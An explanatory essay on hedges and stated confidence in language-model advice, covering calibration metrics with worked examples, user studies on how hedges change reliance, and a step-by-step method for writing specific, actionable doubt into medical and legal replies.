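# Expressed doubt in language model advice: using it for caution without reading it as a confidence estimate

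## Hedges, stated confidence and what each could tell a reader

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. People now ask chatbots that run on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, about drugs, leases, taxes and other matters where a wrong answer can do harm. The replies often contain expressed doubt, which is any sign of uncertainty in the text. This is usually a hedge, a word or sentence that weakens or limits a claim, such as "probably" or "this may not apply to you". When asked how sure it is, a model will also give a figure or a label such as "high". This is its stated confidence, which research papers mostly call verbalised confidence.

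### One question, three replies

Suppose a woman who takes lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with it. The chatbot could simply say yes. It could hedge, saying that she probably can but that anyone with kidney disease or on a diuretic should ask a pharmacist first. Or it could say yes and add "85% confident".

The flat reply gives her only the answer. The hedge gives her something to do and a fact about herself to look into. The 85% gives her a claim about the odds, but she doesn't learn from it what might go wrong or what to do about it, even though it looks more informative than the hedge because it is a number.

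Expressed doubt can prompt a reader to check, ask or wait, which we will call caution. It can also indicate how likely the answer is to be right, which we will call reporting.

A hedge can be useful as a caution even when it carries no information about whether the answer is right. If a chatbot ends every reply about drug combinations with advice to ask a pharmacist, that advice can't help a reader tell right replies from wrong ones. But a reader who follows it before taking anything avoids every mistake the pharmacist would catch, and no one has to know in advance which replies are wrong.

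Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that hedges on every response provides no useful signal, and they count this as the same kind of failure as overconfidence. That seems right if hedges are meant to report the model's confidence, but it leaves out their use in prompting readers to be careful. Constant hedging can fail at that too, because a reader who sees the same sentence fifty times may stop reading it. Hedges also prompt caution only if people act on them, and people do at least double-check hesitant answers more than confident ones.

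A model can also report its confidence accurately without making the reader cautious. Even if 85 of every 100 replies marked 85% are right, the woman might still read the figure as a yes. If hers is one of the other 15, she will have accepted a wrong answer from the model, which is called overreliance.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish uncertainty that comes from the question, for instance because it leaves out context (aleatoric uncertainty), from uncertainty that comes from gaps in what the model knows (epistemic uncertainty). The woman never mentioned her kidneys, an omission the model could fix by asking her but not by knowing more pharmacology. The hedge identifies this missing fact, whereas the 85% combines its effect with that of any gaps in the model's pharmacology, and she has no way to separate the two.

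### Where a confidence figure can come from

Asking the model is one of several ways to get a confidence figure. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sort the existing methods into four families, which differ in how much access to the model they need and how much computing they use. Stated confidence uses the least computing, and it is available to anyone who can type a question because it arrives as text along with the answer.

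Token probability is the probability that the model assigned to the words or option it produced. It comes from the model's output distribution and can't be read from the text. The simplest case is multiple choice. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rescale the model's raw scores for the option letters to sum to one, then use the chosen letter's share. For a longer answer, one multiplies the probabilities of each token given everything before it. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so ten tokens at 0.95 each come to about 0.60. Researchers often correct for length by taking the root that matches the number of tokens, and here the tenth root returns the figure to 0.95.

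Free text creates a second problem, which taking a root does not fix. "Yes, that's fine" and "Those two are safe together" give the same advice in different words, and the model has to divide its probability between them. A low token probability may therefore mean only that the same advice can be worded in many ways.

Answer agreement avoids this by ignoring the probabilities and counting how often an answer comes back when the same question is asked several times in fresh conversations. If seven replies out of ten are "yes", two are "only for a few days" and one is "no", agreement on "yes" is 70%. Deciding which replies count as the same takes some care, and a version called semantic entropy makes this step explicit. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes it as sampling a set of answers, grouping them by meaning, and measuring uncertainty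 over the groups. In its simplest form, which just counts samples, ten replies with one meaning score 0, the seven-two-one split scores 0.80, and ten replies with ten meanings score 2.30 (using natural logarithms). Fuller versions weight each group by the token probabilities of its members. Either way, each question requires ten replies, and a model that repeats the same mistake ten times gets a perfect score.

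The remaining methods use probes, small classifiers that researchers train to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. Using a probe requires access to those activations.

A chat user has the fewest of these signals. She sees the model's text, can ask for a confidence figure, and can repeat her question in new chats to see whether the answer changes, but she can't get token probabilities. A developer who calls the model from a program can automate the repeated questions, but whether he gets token probabilities depends on the vendor and the model. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)*, a guide for developers who call Claude through OpenAI's software library, lists the field that requests them as ignored. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* warns that support for such settings differs between models, particularly for newer reasoning models.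 A post on the company's user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message according to which token probabilities are unavailable for all reasoning models. Only someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can count on having all four kinds of signal.

Signals that are harder to get are not necessarily more accurate. Zhang and colleagues do not treat token probabilities as the truth about a model's uncertainty, since these are often miscalibrated too. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that a model can have good token probabilities and bad stated confidence, or the reverse. A test of one therefore provides little evidence about the other, and anyone who reports that a model "knows when it is unsure" should say which signal they mean.

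### Scoring 100 answers

Judging any of these signals requires a confidence figure for each answer and a verdict on whether that answer was right. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 80 right. Model A assigns 80% confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 90% to 85 of its answers and 30% to the other 15.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 80% on all 100 | 90% on 85, 30% on 15 |
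| Right answers | 80 of 100 | 78 of the 85, 2 of the 15 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.04 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.086 |

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A model is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise for every other confidence level it uses. Calibration is measured over a set of answers, so a reader can't use it to tell which answers in the set are wrong.

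Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. For each group of answers with similar confidence, it takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy, then averages these gaps, weighted by each group's share of the answers. Model A has one group and no gap, so its ECE is 0. Model B's 90% group is right 91.8% of the time, a gap of 1.8 points on 85% of the answers, and its 30% group is right 13.3% of the time, a gap of 16.7 points on 15% of them. Lower is better, so Model B's ECE of 0.04 is worse than Model A's.

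The choice of groups affects ECE more than is ideal. Putting all of Model B's answers in one group, without changing the model, gives an average confidence of 81%, an accuracy of 80% and an ECE of 0.01.

Discrimination is how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect signal scores 1. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) states the convention that ties count as half. Every pair from Model A is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing. Model B has 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, which make 1,600 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,014 of them, and 572 are ties. Adding half the ties gives 1,300 out of 1,600, or about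 0.81.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures. Adding nine points to each of Model B's figures, making them 99% and 39%, leaves AUROC unchanged but raises ECE to 0.10. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense criticize AUROC for this and call it less useful for deployment, but that depends on the deployment. The order is enough for someone deciding which answers to check first, while someone weighing the odds of an error against the harm it would do needs figures that match how often the answers are right.

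The Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 in a paper on weather forecasts, responds to both. Each answer counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the score is the average squared difference between that value and the stated confidence. Model A is off by 0.2 on 80 answers and by 0.8 on 20, which gives 0.16. Model B scores 0.086, and lower is again better. The score also rewards stating confidence honestly, because the expected score is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being right. For an answer with an 80% chance of being right, stating 80% gives an expected score of 0.16, stating 100% gives 0.20, and stating 50% gives 0.25.

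Splitting the Brier score into three parts shows where Model B's advantage comes from. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) credits this split to the meteorological literature. The first part measures miscalibration and adds to the score. The second measures how well the answers are sorted into groups with different accuracy, and subtracts from it. The third is a constant that reflects how mixed the results are overall, and it is 0.16 for both models. The first two parts are zero for Model A. For Model B, miscalibration adds 0.004 and sorting subtracts 0.078.

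Suppose a pharmacist has time to check 15 of the 100 answers. With Model A she has to pick at random, so on average she catches three errors and misses 17. With Model B she can check the 15 answers marked 30% and catch 13 errors, but she misses the other seven, which are all marked 90%. Model A is better calibrated on these answers, but its confidence scores don't help her choose which to check. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* that a constant score equal to the overall accuracy can reach an ECE of zero with no useful ranking.

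A hundred answers is also a small sample. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) explains that ECE runs high in small samples because the accuracy in each group is a noisy estimate. If Model B's figures were exactly right in the long run, chance alone would still produce an average ECE of just under 0.04 on 100 answers split 85 and 15. Its measured 0.04 is therefore no evidence of miscalibration, and Model A's ECE is exactly zero partly because the example uses round numbers. The difference in AUROC is far too large to be due to chance.

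### Matching accuracy without epistemic access

None of these measures shows how a model arrives at its figures. A model has epistemic access if it can detect its own state of knowledge and report what it detects. Without that access, it can still produce plausible statements about how sure it is, much as people write "I'm fairly certain" out of habit.

A system's correct report about its internal states is weak evidence that it has privileged access to them. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping man's temperature, shows him the thermometer when he wakes, and asks whether he has a fever. He answers correctly, but he does so by reading the thermometer, as anyone else in the room could have done. They therefore count a process as introspection only if it gives information about a system's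 internal states more reliably than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation.

Model A need not pass this test. Its 80% could come from a line in its instructions that mentions its average score, or from a habit of writing "80%" that happens to match that score. Model B's figures do separate right answers from wrong ones, but suppose the 15 questions it marked 30% all concerned rarely prescribed drugs. Anyone who read those questions could guess that a language model would do badly on them. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes public features of a question, which any model can pick up by processing it, from private ones, such as whether this model recalled the fact. Model B's AUROC of 0.81 could come entirely from the drug names, which are public features.

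Testing whether a model has information about its own accuracy that an outsider lacks would require giving a second model the same questions and answers, having it predict which answers are right, and checking whether the first model predicts better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results of similar comparisons as mixed. Even a positive result would not show that the model's stated confidence reflects this information, because a signal in its activations might never affect the figure it writes down.

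The pharmacist who can make only 15 checks may not care how the models arrive at their confidence figures, and she has little reason to while the questions stay the same. The source of the figures matters when the questions change. If Model A moves to harder questions and gets half of them right, a figure that comes from habit stays at 80%, so its ECE rises from 0 to 0.30 and its Brier score from 0.16 to 0.34. If Model B goes by drug names, its confidence could miss a change in the patient's condition. Ibuprofen and lisinopril are both common drugs, so it would give 90% confidence with an unhedged "yes" to the woman in the example, even if her kidneys were failing.

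## How expressed doubt changes what people do with advice

A hedge helps the woman who takes lisinopril only if she notices it, takes it as a reason to check, and then checks. Researchers usually study this by showing people a model's answers with and without hedges and recording which ones they accept. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews such studies and distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it, and relying on it. Nearly every study it reviews measures reliance, and few measure doubt or checking directly. So when people in an experiment reject more answers, they may have looked those answers up or simply ignored them.

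### How readers take the wording

Readers respond strongly to hedges when they have little else to go on. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how often people relied on a model's answer depending on the phrase that introduced it. People relied on 4% of answers after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's", and 96% after "I am certain it's". Since all the percentages are multiples of four, each phrase probably had only about 25 readings. That is enough to show a clear difference between the extremes, but too few to show that people rely more on "fairly sure" than on "pretty sure".

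Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) note in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* that people tend to rely on plain answers, with no stated doubt or certainty, even more than on answers worded with certainty. So if a model hedges only some of its answers, readers may assume the others are safe to rely on.

The same hedge can also have different effects in different languages. Rathi and colleagues recruited three groups of 45 bilingual people, who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, and gave each person 30 geography questions in each of their two languages. People saw the opening words of a model's reply and chose whether to use the reply or look the answer up later. In French and German, weak and moderate phrases worked about as they did in English. In Japanese, people relied more on answers with any confidence phrase, including weak ones, than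 they did in English.

The likely reason is that Japanese speakers hedge as a matter of course, so a hedge conveys less doubt. GPT-4o showed the same pattern. When the researchers prompted it to include a confidence phrase, it used a weak one in 59% of its Japanese answers, whereas 96% of its English phrases were moderate or strong. A developer who tests a hedge on English readers and then translates it can't assume it will make Japanese readers as cautious.

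Rathi and colleagues cite *Confronting verbalized uncertainty* (2025), by Xu, Song and Lee, for the finding that medium levels of expressed uncertainty increased trust. An adviser who admits some doubt may seem more honest. If so, a mild hedge could make a wrong answer more persuasive.

The bilingual readers saw only the opening words of a reply, while chatbots usually give a full answer with an explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge from a model's explanation how likely its answer was to be right. People overestimated accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, even when the answers were no more accurate.

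The researchers then had the models write each explanation in nine versions, combining three levels of confidence with three lengths. When the wording matched the model's token probabilities, readers estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that hedges can be useful when they follow an informative signal. But Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that spread the models' confidence fairly evenly from low to high, so hedges were more informative than they would be on a set of mostly easy questions. They also measured what people believed about the answers, not what people decided to do, such as whether to take a pill.

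### Hedges placed at random

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) found evidence that hedges can improve decisions even when they are placed at random. They put their hypotheses and analysis plan on record before collecting data, a practice called pre-registration. They then gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer from memory. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from "AI system A", an invented search engine whose text the researchers had taken, with small changes, from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of its eight answers were wrong.

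One of these three groups saw no hedges. In the other two, a randomly chosen half of the answers opened with a hedge, worded in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). All participants could also use any other source.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
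| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 | |
| Final answer was correct | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 | |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group without hedges. The agreement figure for the group without AI is how often people reached the same answer on their own.

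First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" lowered agreement by 6 points and raised accuracy by 9. Impersonal hedges such as "it's not clear" moved both in the same direction, but by less, and neither change was significant. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement, confidence or accuracy, so these results don't show that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones. The groups differed only in how willing people were to use the system.

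A second comparison, between answers with and without a hedge within each hedged group, points the other way. The impersonal hedge significantly lowered agreement, from 84.7% to 70.9%. The first-person hedge lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not significant.

In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues found that random hedges lowered people's acceptance of wrong answers more than of right ones. This would explain why the hedges made people more accurate. Half of the system's answers were wrong, and the questions were yes-or-no, so rejecting a wrong answer left only the correct one. If hedges had made people reject right and wrong answers equally often, the gains and losses would have cancelled out. A first-person hedge lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 56% to 48%, and of right answers from 92% to 89%. Impersonal hedges lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 67% to 52%,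 and of right answers from 95% to 83%.

The hedges could not have shown people which answers were wrong, so people must have found out some other way. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search on 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones, a significant difference. Searching tends to confirm right answers and expose wrong ones. The hedges helped by prompting caution, which worked because people had another source to check.

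The hedges may also have made people more careful in general. When an answer was wrong but carried no hedge, the first-person group still got 44% right, against 33% on wrong answers in the group that never saw a hedge. These estimates come from separate exploratory models, so the gap is only suggestive. More general caution would explain why the first-person group was more accurate than the group that saw no hedges, yet hardly more accurate on hedged answers than on unhedged ones (75.7% against 73.6%). Later papers have cited the experiment as showing that hedges reduce reliance without improving accuracy, which fits the comparison within the first-person group but overlooks its significant gain over the group that saw no hedges.

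The setting favored hedges because the search engine got half its answers wrong and so deserved a lot of suspicion. People who never saw its answers did at least as well as those who saw them with hedges. The engine was also fictional, so no one had built up trust in it over months of use. The participants were paid crowdworkers in the United States who answered set questions in a single session, and Kim and colleagues warn that people may act differently when the symptoms are their own.

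Participants also differed in what they thought the hedges meant. Of the 186 people who saw them, 102 thought the system had been unable to answer the question properly. A few thought it was avoiding liability or following a rule about medical advice. Someone who reads a hedge as legal boilerplate has little reason to check the advice.

### Hedges on the wrong answers, and on the right ones

When readers can't easily check an answer, a hedge isn't much use unless it appears on the answers that warrant doubt. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested how much this matters in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, using recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 picks it out and places it. The person can see the target pattern but not the pieces or the model's board, so they depend on the model's messages to know whether it understood.

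The researchers asked 210 people in the United Kingdom to take the describer's side, read the recorded conversation up to one of the model's moves, and say whether they would accept the move, undo it, ask about it or give a clearer instruction. The model had picked the right piece in only 36% of these moves. Each person saw one of five versions:

| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
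|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Original message plus a description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, plus hedges on about half the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, plus hedges placed by the model's own estimate | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message plus a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. Describing the piece precisely, even without a hedge, lowered acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points without lowering acceptance of right ones. When a message describes what the model did, people can compare that with what they asked for.

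In the third version, the researchers used their knowledge of the correct piece to put hedges only on wrong moves, which no deployed system could do. Acceptance of the hedged moves fell from 59% to 34%, a significant difference. Acceptance of right moves, which were never hedged, fell from 79% to 74%, which was not significant. People in this group judged the moves about as well as people who could see the board.

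The fourth version is closer to what a real system could do. The researchers separately asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge whenever it spread the probability widely enough across the pieces. Of the 42 moves this rule hedged, 29 were wrong, a precision of 69%. Hedging moves at random would have done nearly as well, because 64% of all the moves were wrong.

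These hedges were much less helpful. Acceptance of the wrong moves they flagged fell from 57% to 41%, which was not significant. Acceptance of the 13 right moves they flagged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%, a larger fall than either set of hedges produced on the wrong moves it flagged. Poelitz and colleagues did not test this fall for significance. Across all right moves, acceptance fell by 18 points, which just missed significance. A hedge seems to deter people from accepting a right answer at least as much as a wrong one.

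The wrong moves that the rule failed to hedge are more worrying. People accepted 62% of them, compared with 56% when nobody saw any hedges, and rated them as more likely to be correct. People may have learned that the model hedges when it is uncertain, and then taken a missing hedge as a sign that the move was right. We can call this false reassurance. The woman in the earlier example would experience it if her chatbot hedged about rare drugs and then gave her a plain "yes" about ibuprofen.

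But the evidence for false reassurance is weak, since the rise was only 6 points and not significant. In the version with hedges only on wrong moves, acceptance of the unhedged errors fell from 51% to 37%. In the medical experiment, people who saw some hedged answers were, if anything, more careful with the unhedged ones than people who saw no hedges at all. Hedges can apparently make people more careful in general or less careful with unhedged answers, and nobody has yet shown when each effect is stronger. Designers should therefore treat false reassurance as a risk to test for.

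In the study by Poelitz and colleagues, hedges based on the model's own estimate left people significantly worse at telling right moves from wrong ones than the perfectly placed hedges did, but not significantly worse than descriptions with no hedges. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that such hedges can do more harm than good. The participants also judged recordings, so a question to the model never got a reply. In a live game, a mistaken hedge might have led to only one more exchange.

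### Marking doubt inside an answer

A developer might hope to avoid these problems by showing where in an answer the doubt lies. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of displaying uncertainty, using a design adapted from the medical search experiment. It again used eight hard medical questions, four of which the model answered correctly. There were four groups of 48 people. The first group saw the answers with no sign of uncertainty, and the second saw a bar with one uncertainty figure for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and arguments for and against it, each with its own figure. The fourth saw the answer with uncertain words shaded in red.

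None of the displays made people more accurate. The four groups got between 62% and 66% of their answers right, with no significant differences. Shading made people agree with the model more often, 73% of the time compared with 67% for plain answers. The bar and the diagram did not change agreement.

The diagram had a different effect. People who saw it checked less, clicking on the model's links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group with plain answers, and searching the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Both differences were significant. People who saw the diagram were also less confident in their final answers, but no more accurate.

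Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge reliability without going to outside sources. That may be right, but it isn't reassuring, because the figures in the diagram came from the model's own statements about its confidence. People were relying on the model's assessment of itself instead of an independent check. This more detailed display of doubt made people less likely to consult other sources, whereas a hedge in the medical search experiment made them more likely to.

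The size of this effect is uncertain. A second analysis, which splits the questions by whether the model was right, puts the rates of link clicks in the diagram group at 12% and 20%, well below the 32% in the main analysis. The design also can't separate the effect of where a display puts the doubt from the effect of how the researchers computed it, since the shading used token probabilities and the other two displays used stated confidence. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this as realistic, because each kind of display normally comes with its own method. But the rise in agreement could still be due to how the doubt was computed. For example, a reader who sees red on words that merely have good synonyms may conclude that the rest of the answer is sound.

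### What it costs to hedge everything

A cautious developer might have a model hedge every answer, since it may be unable to identify the wrong ones. Suppose the model is right on 80 of 100 answers, and that a hedge lowers acceptance by 25 percentage points, about as much as it did on the hedged errors in the puzzle study. People would then accept 5 fewer of the 20 wrong answers and 20 fewer of the 80 right ones. Hedging every answer is therefore worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 4 times as much harm as accepting a right one does good.

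The 25 points turn out not to matter. Let p be the model's accuracy, d the fall in acceptance, C the cost of an accepted error and V the value of an accepted right answer. For each answer, the hedge saves d(1 − p)C on average and loses dpV. The d cancels, so hedging everything pays only if

C / V > p / (1 − p).

For blanket hedging to help when a model is 50% accurate, accepting a wrong answer must do more harm than accepting a right answer does good. At 90% accuracy the harm must be more than 9 times the benefit, and at 95% more than 19 times. Blanket hedging therefore becomes harder to justify as models become more accurate, because more of the hedges fall on right answers.

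This calculation assumes that a hedge lowers acceptance of right and wrong answers equally. If it lowers acceptance of right answers by r points and of wrong answers by w points, the threshold is p/(1 − p) multiplied by r/w. The two experiments with worded hedges provide rough values for r and w:

| Hedge | Fall for right answers (r) | Fall for wrong answers (w) | Threshold for C/V at 80% accuracy |
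|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effect on all answers | 25 | 25 | 4 |
| First-person, at random, medical questions | 3.0 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| Impersonal, at random, medical questions | 11.7 | 15.2 | 3.1 |
| On wrong moves only, puzzle | 4.9 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| By the model's own estimate, puzzle | 18.5 | 6.9 | 10.7 |

The medical figures compare hedged answers with unhedged ones, while the puzzle figures compare whole groups that saw hedges on some moves with the group that saw only descriptions. All the figures are noisy, and neither decrease in the last row is statistically significant. They also come from systems that were right half the time or less, and readers might react differently to a system that is right 80% of the time. Still, the figures vary enough to suggest that hedging could be worth doing even for trivial errors, or only for errors that do more than ten times as much harm as a right answer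 does good, depending on where the hedges fall and whether readers can check the advice.

The table also shows that the medical result depends on the search engine having been wrong half the time. If the engine were right on 80% of questions and readers reacted to impersonal hedges in the same way, a hedge on every answer would lower the readers' own accuracy from about 82% to 76% rather than raise it. That could still be worthwhile if the errors were dangerous.

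Using a single value for C is also a simplification. In drug advice, most errors may be harmless and a few fatal, so nearly all the benefit of hedging comes from hedges on the fatal ones. The formula gives the right result on average only if people are equally likely to heed a hedge whether the error is harmless or fatal.

The formula also assumes that hedges keep working with repeated use. People in the medical experiment saw four hedges in about twenty minutes, which is weak evidence about how someone would respond to one in every reply for a year. The closest thing to a permanent hedge is the general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues find that such warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they review. In one of the studies they cover, medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice just as readily with the notice as without it.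 Hedges are common in Japanese and people discount them, which also suggests that frequent hedges lose their effect. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better than general notices, and helped people detect errors across three kinds of task.

Blanket hedging looks bad mainly on the assumption that a reader who doesn't accept an answer ends up with nothing. But the woman who asked about ibuprofen can ring a pharmacist. If everyone who hesitates makes such a check, and the check is always right, no right answer is lost. In the example with 100 answers, the hedges lead to 25 checks, of which 20 confirm the model's answer and 5 catch an error. Hedging every answer is then worthwhile if an error is worse than the burden of 5 checks, or more generally 1/(1 − p) checks, and twice that if the check catches only half the errors. A call to a pharmacist takes a few minutes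 and kidney damage can last for life, so the hedge is worthwhile for her. The earlier calculation is more accurate for someone who asks at night, with no pharmacist to ring and a fever that ibuprofen would bring down.

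## Writing doubt into sensitive advice

Someone who has a fever at night and can't reach a pharmacist needs advice she can use right away, so telling her to "consult a healthcare professional" doesn't help. She needs to know which part of the answer might be wrong for her, how to find out, and what to do in the meantime.

A developer can write hedges that do this, or check the ones a model has written, in five steps:

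1. Find the claim that would do the most harm if it were wrong. This is often a dose, a deadline, a sum of money or the word "safe".
2. Work out why that claim is in doubt.
3. Put the hedge in the same sentence as the claim, or in the next one.
4. Name the fact that would change the answer.
5. Tell the reader what to do next, and by when.

The procedure starts from harm because a reviewer can judge harm by reading the reply. A wrong dose is dangerous however confident the model was, so the reviewer doesn't need to estimate its confidence.

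The experiments with readers support parts of this five-step approach. People caught more errors when a message described exactly what the model had done, and even random hedges helped people who could look the answer up. But none of the experiments tested all five steps together, so a developer should test them on real readers before adopting them.

### Four reasons for doubt

Suppose a man with a worn knee asks a chatbot what to do about the pain. The answer could be uncertain for at least four reasons, and he should respond differently to each.

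| Why the answer is in doubt | Sample sentence | What he should do |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is unsettled | "Trials disagree about whether glucosamine eases knee pain." | Skip it, or try it for a set period and stop if nothing changes |
| Facts about him are missing | "Ibuprofen could be dangerous for you if you've ever had a stomach ulcer." | Supply the fact, or assume that the risk applies |
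| The model may have the fact wrong | "I may have the daily limit wrong, so go by the one on the packet." | Check a source outside the model |
| The choice turns on his values | "Surgery would probably help more in the end, but recovery takes months. Only you can say if that's worth it now." | Decide which matters more to him |

To tell these kinds of doubt apart, it helps to imagine a good specialist answering the same question. If she would still be unsure after reading the man's whole medical record, the evidence is unsettled. If she would ask him something before answering, a fact is missing. If she would answer at once, the only doubt is whether the model is right. If she would advise two men with identical knees differently because one dreads hospitals more than he minds limping, the choice depends on values.

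Giving the wrong reason for doubt misleads people about where to find the answer. If a model writes that "experts disagree" about the daily limit for ibuprofen, when the limit is established but the model may have it wrong, a user will think that nobody knows the limit and won't check the packet. If it writes "I could be wrong about this" when he asks whether to have surgery, he may look for an expert to make a decision that only he can make.

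A reviewer can often tell from the question alone whether the evidence is unsettled, facts are missing or the answer depends on values. The model's factual errors are much harder to spot, and the model may not be able to detect them either. It is safer to choose which claims to flag by their type. Doses, deadlines, prices, phone numbers and citations are easy to get slightly wrong, and a reader can usually check them in a minute. A developer can require a pointer to the packet or official page beside each one, however sure the model sounds.

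A general disclaimer such as "I'm an AI and can make mistakes, so please consult a professional" does none of this. It doesn't point to a specific claim or missing fact, or say which professional to ask, what to ask, or how soon. One way to catch such sentences is to check whether they would fit just as well under advice on an unrelated subject, such as mortgages. If they would, they aren't helping the man with his knee.

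### Two replies, before and after

Here is a typical cautious reply to the woman who takes lisinopril and wants to know whether she can add ibuprofen:

> "Ibuprofen and lisinopril are generally safe together for many people. However, everyone is different and there may be some risks. I'm not a doctor, so please consult a healthcare professional before taking any medication."

Two of the three sentences express doubt, but she learns almost nothing from them. The claim that could hurt her is "generally safe together". It is in doubt because the chatbot knows nothing about her kidneys or her other medicines, and "everyone is different" doesn't tell her that these are what matter. A revised reply could read:

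> "Don't take ibuprofen with lisinopril if you have kidney disease or heart failure, take a diuretic (a water pill), or are dehydrated, because the two together could damage your kidneys. For most other people a day or two of ibuprofen is fine, but call a pharmacist before the first dose and read out everything you take. If you can't reach one tonight, acetaminophen at the dose on the label is usually the safer choice for a fever, unless you have liver disease."

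The revision is about two and a half times as long, but the extra words give her conditions she can check against her own situation and something to do. The last sentence is for when the pharmacies are closed and she can't ask a pharmacist. If a reply relies on a check the reader may not be able to make, it should also give her something reasonably safe to do without it.

In the second case, a tenant in the United States has received court papers from his landlord and asks how long he has to respond:

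> "You typically have 30 days to respond to a court summons. Deadlines vary by location and type of case, and this is not legal advice. Consider consulting an attorney about your specific situation."

This hedge is at least next to the right claim. But "deadlines vary" could mean that he has 20 days or 60, and he has no reason to hurry. Courts often give tenants much less time to answer an eviction case than they give defendants in other lawsuits. If he relies on the 30 days, he could lose his home before he has answered. A better reply would be:

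> "I'd assume you have only a few days, because courts often set short deadlines for eviction cases and I could have yours wrong. I'd look for the deadline on the summons now, then call the court clerk today and ask for the last day to file a written answer. If you miss it, the judge may be able to rule for your landlord without hearing from you. If you tell me your state and the date you got the papers, I can help you find the right form."

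The revised reply gives no number of days. A tenant could lose the case if he thinks he has more time than he does, whereas thinking he has less loses him an afternoon. When one mistake is so much worse than the other, the reply should tell the reader to assume the safer answer until he has checked. "Deadlines vary" leaves him to guess, and people who hope for more time will probably guess that they have it.

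Both revisions still need review by a pharmacist or a lawyer before the public sees them, because the procedure can improve how a reply deals with doubt but can't make its claims true.

### Where hedging does harm

Suppose the woman writes back that her lips and tongue are swelling. Lisinopril can cause this, and the swelling can block her airway. The swelling could also be a mild reaction to something she ate. The reply should open with "Call emergency services now," even though the chatbot can't determine the cause.

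That instruction doesn't depend on the diagnosis. If a missed emergency is 1,000 times as bad as a needless ambulance, calling is the right choice whenever the chance of real danger is above 1 in 1,000. Calling can therefore be almost certainly right even when the diagnosis is very uncertain. Any doubt belongs in a later sentence about the cause, such as "This may be a reaction to lisinopril." If the chatbot writes "You may want to consider seeking medical attention," it puts the doubt in the instruction and may lead her to wait.

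When someone writes that they are thinking about suicide, whoever replies can't be sure how much danger the person is in. The way to deal with that doubt is to ask "Are you safe right now?" and give the number of a crisis line with a plain request to call it, leaving out any paragraph about the limits of AI, which would only delay the number.

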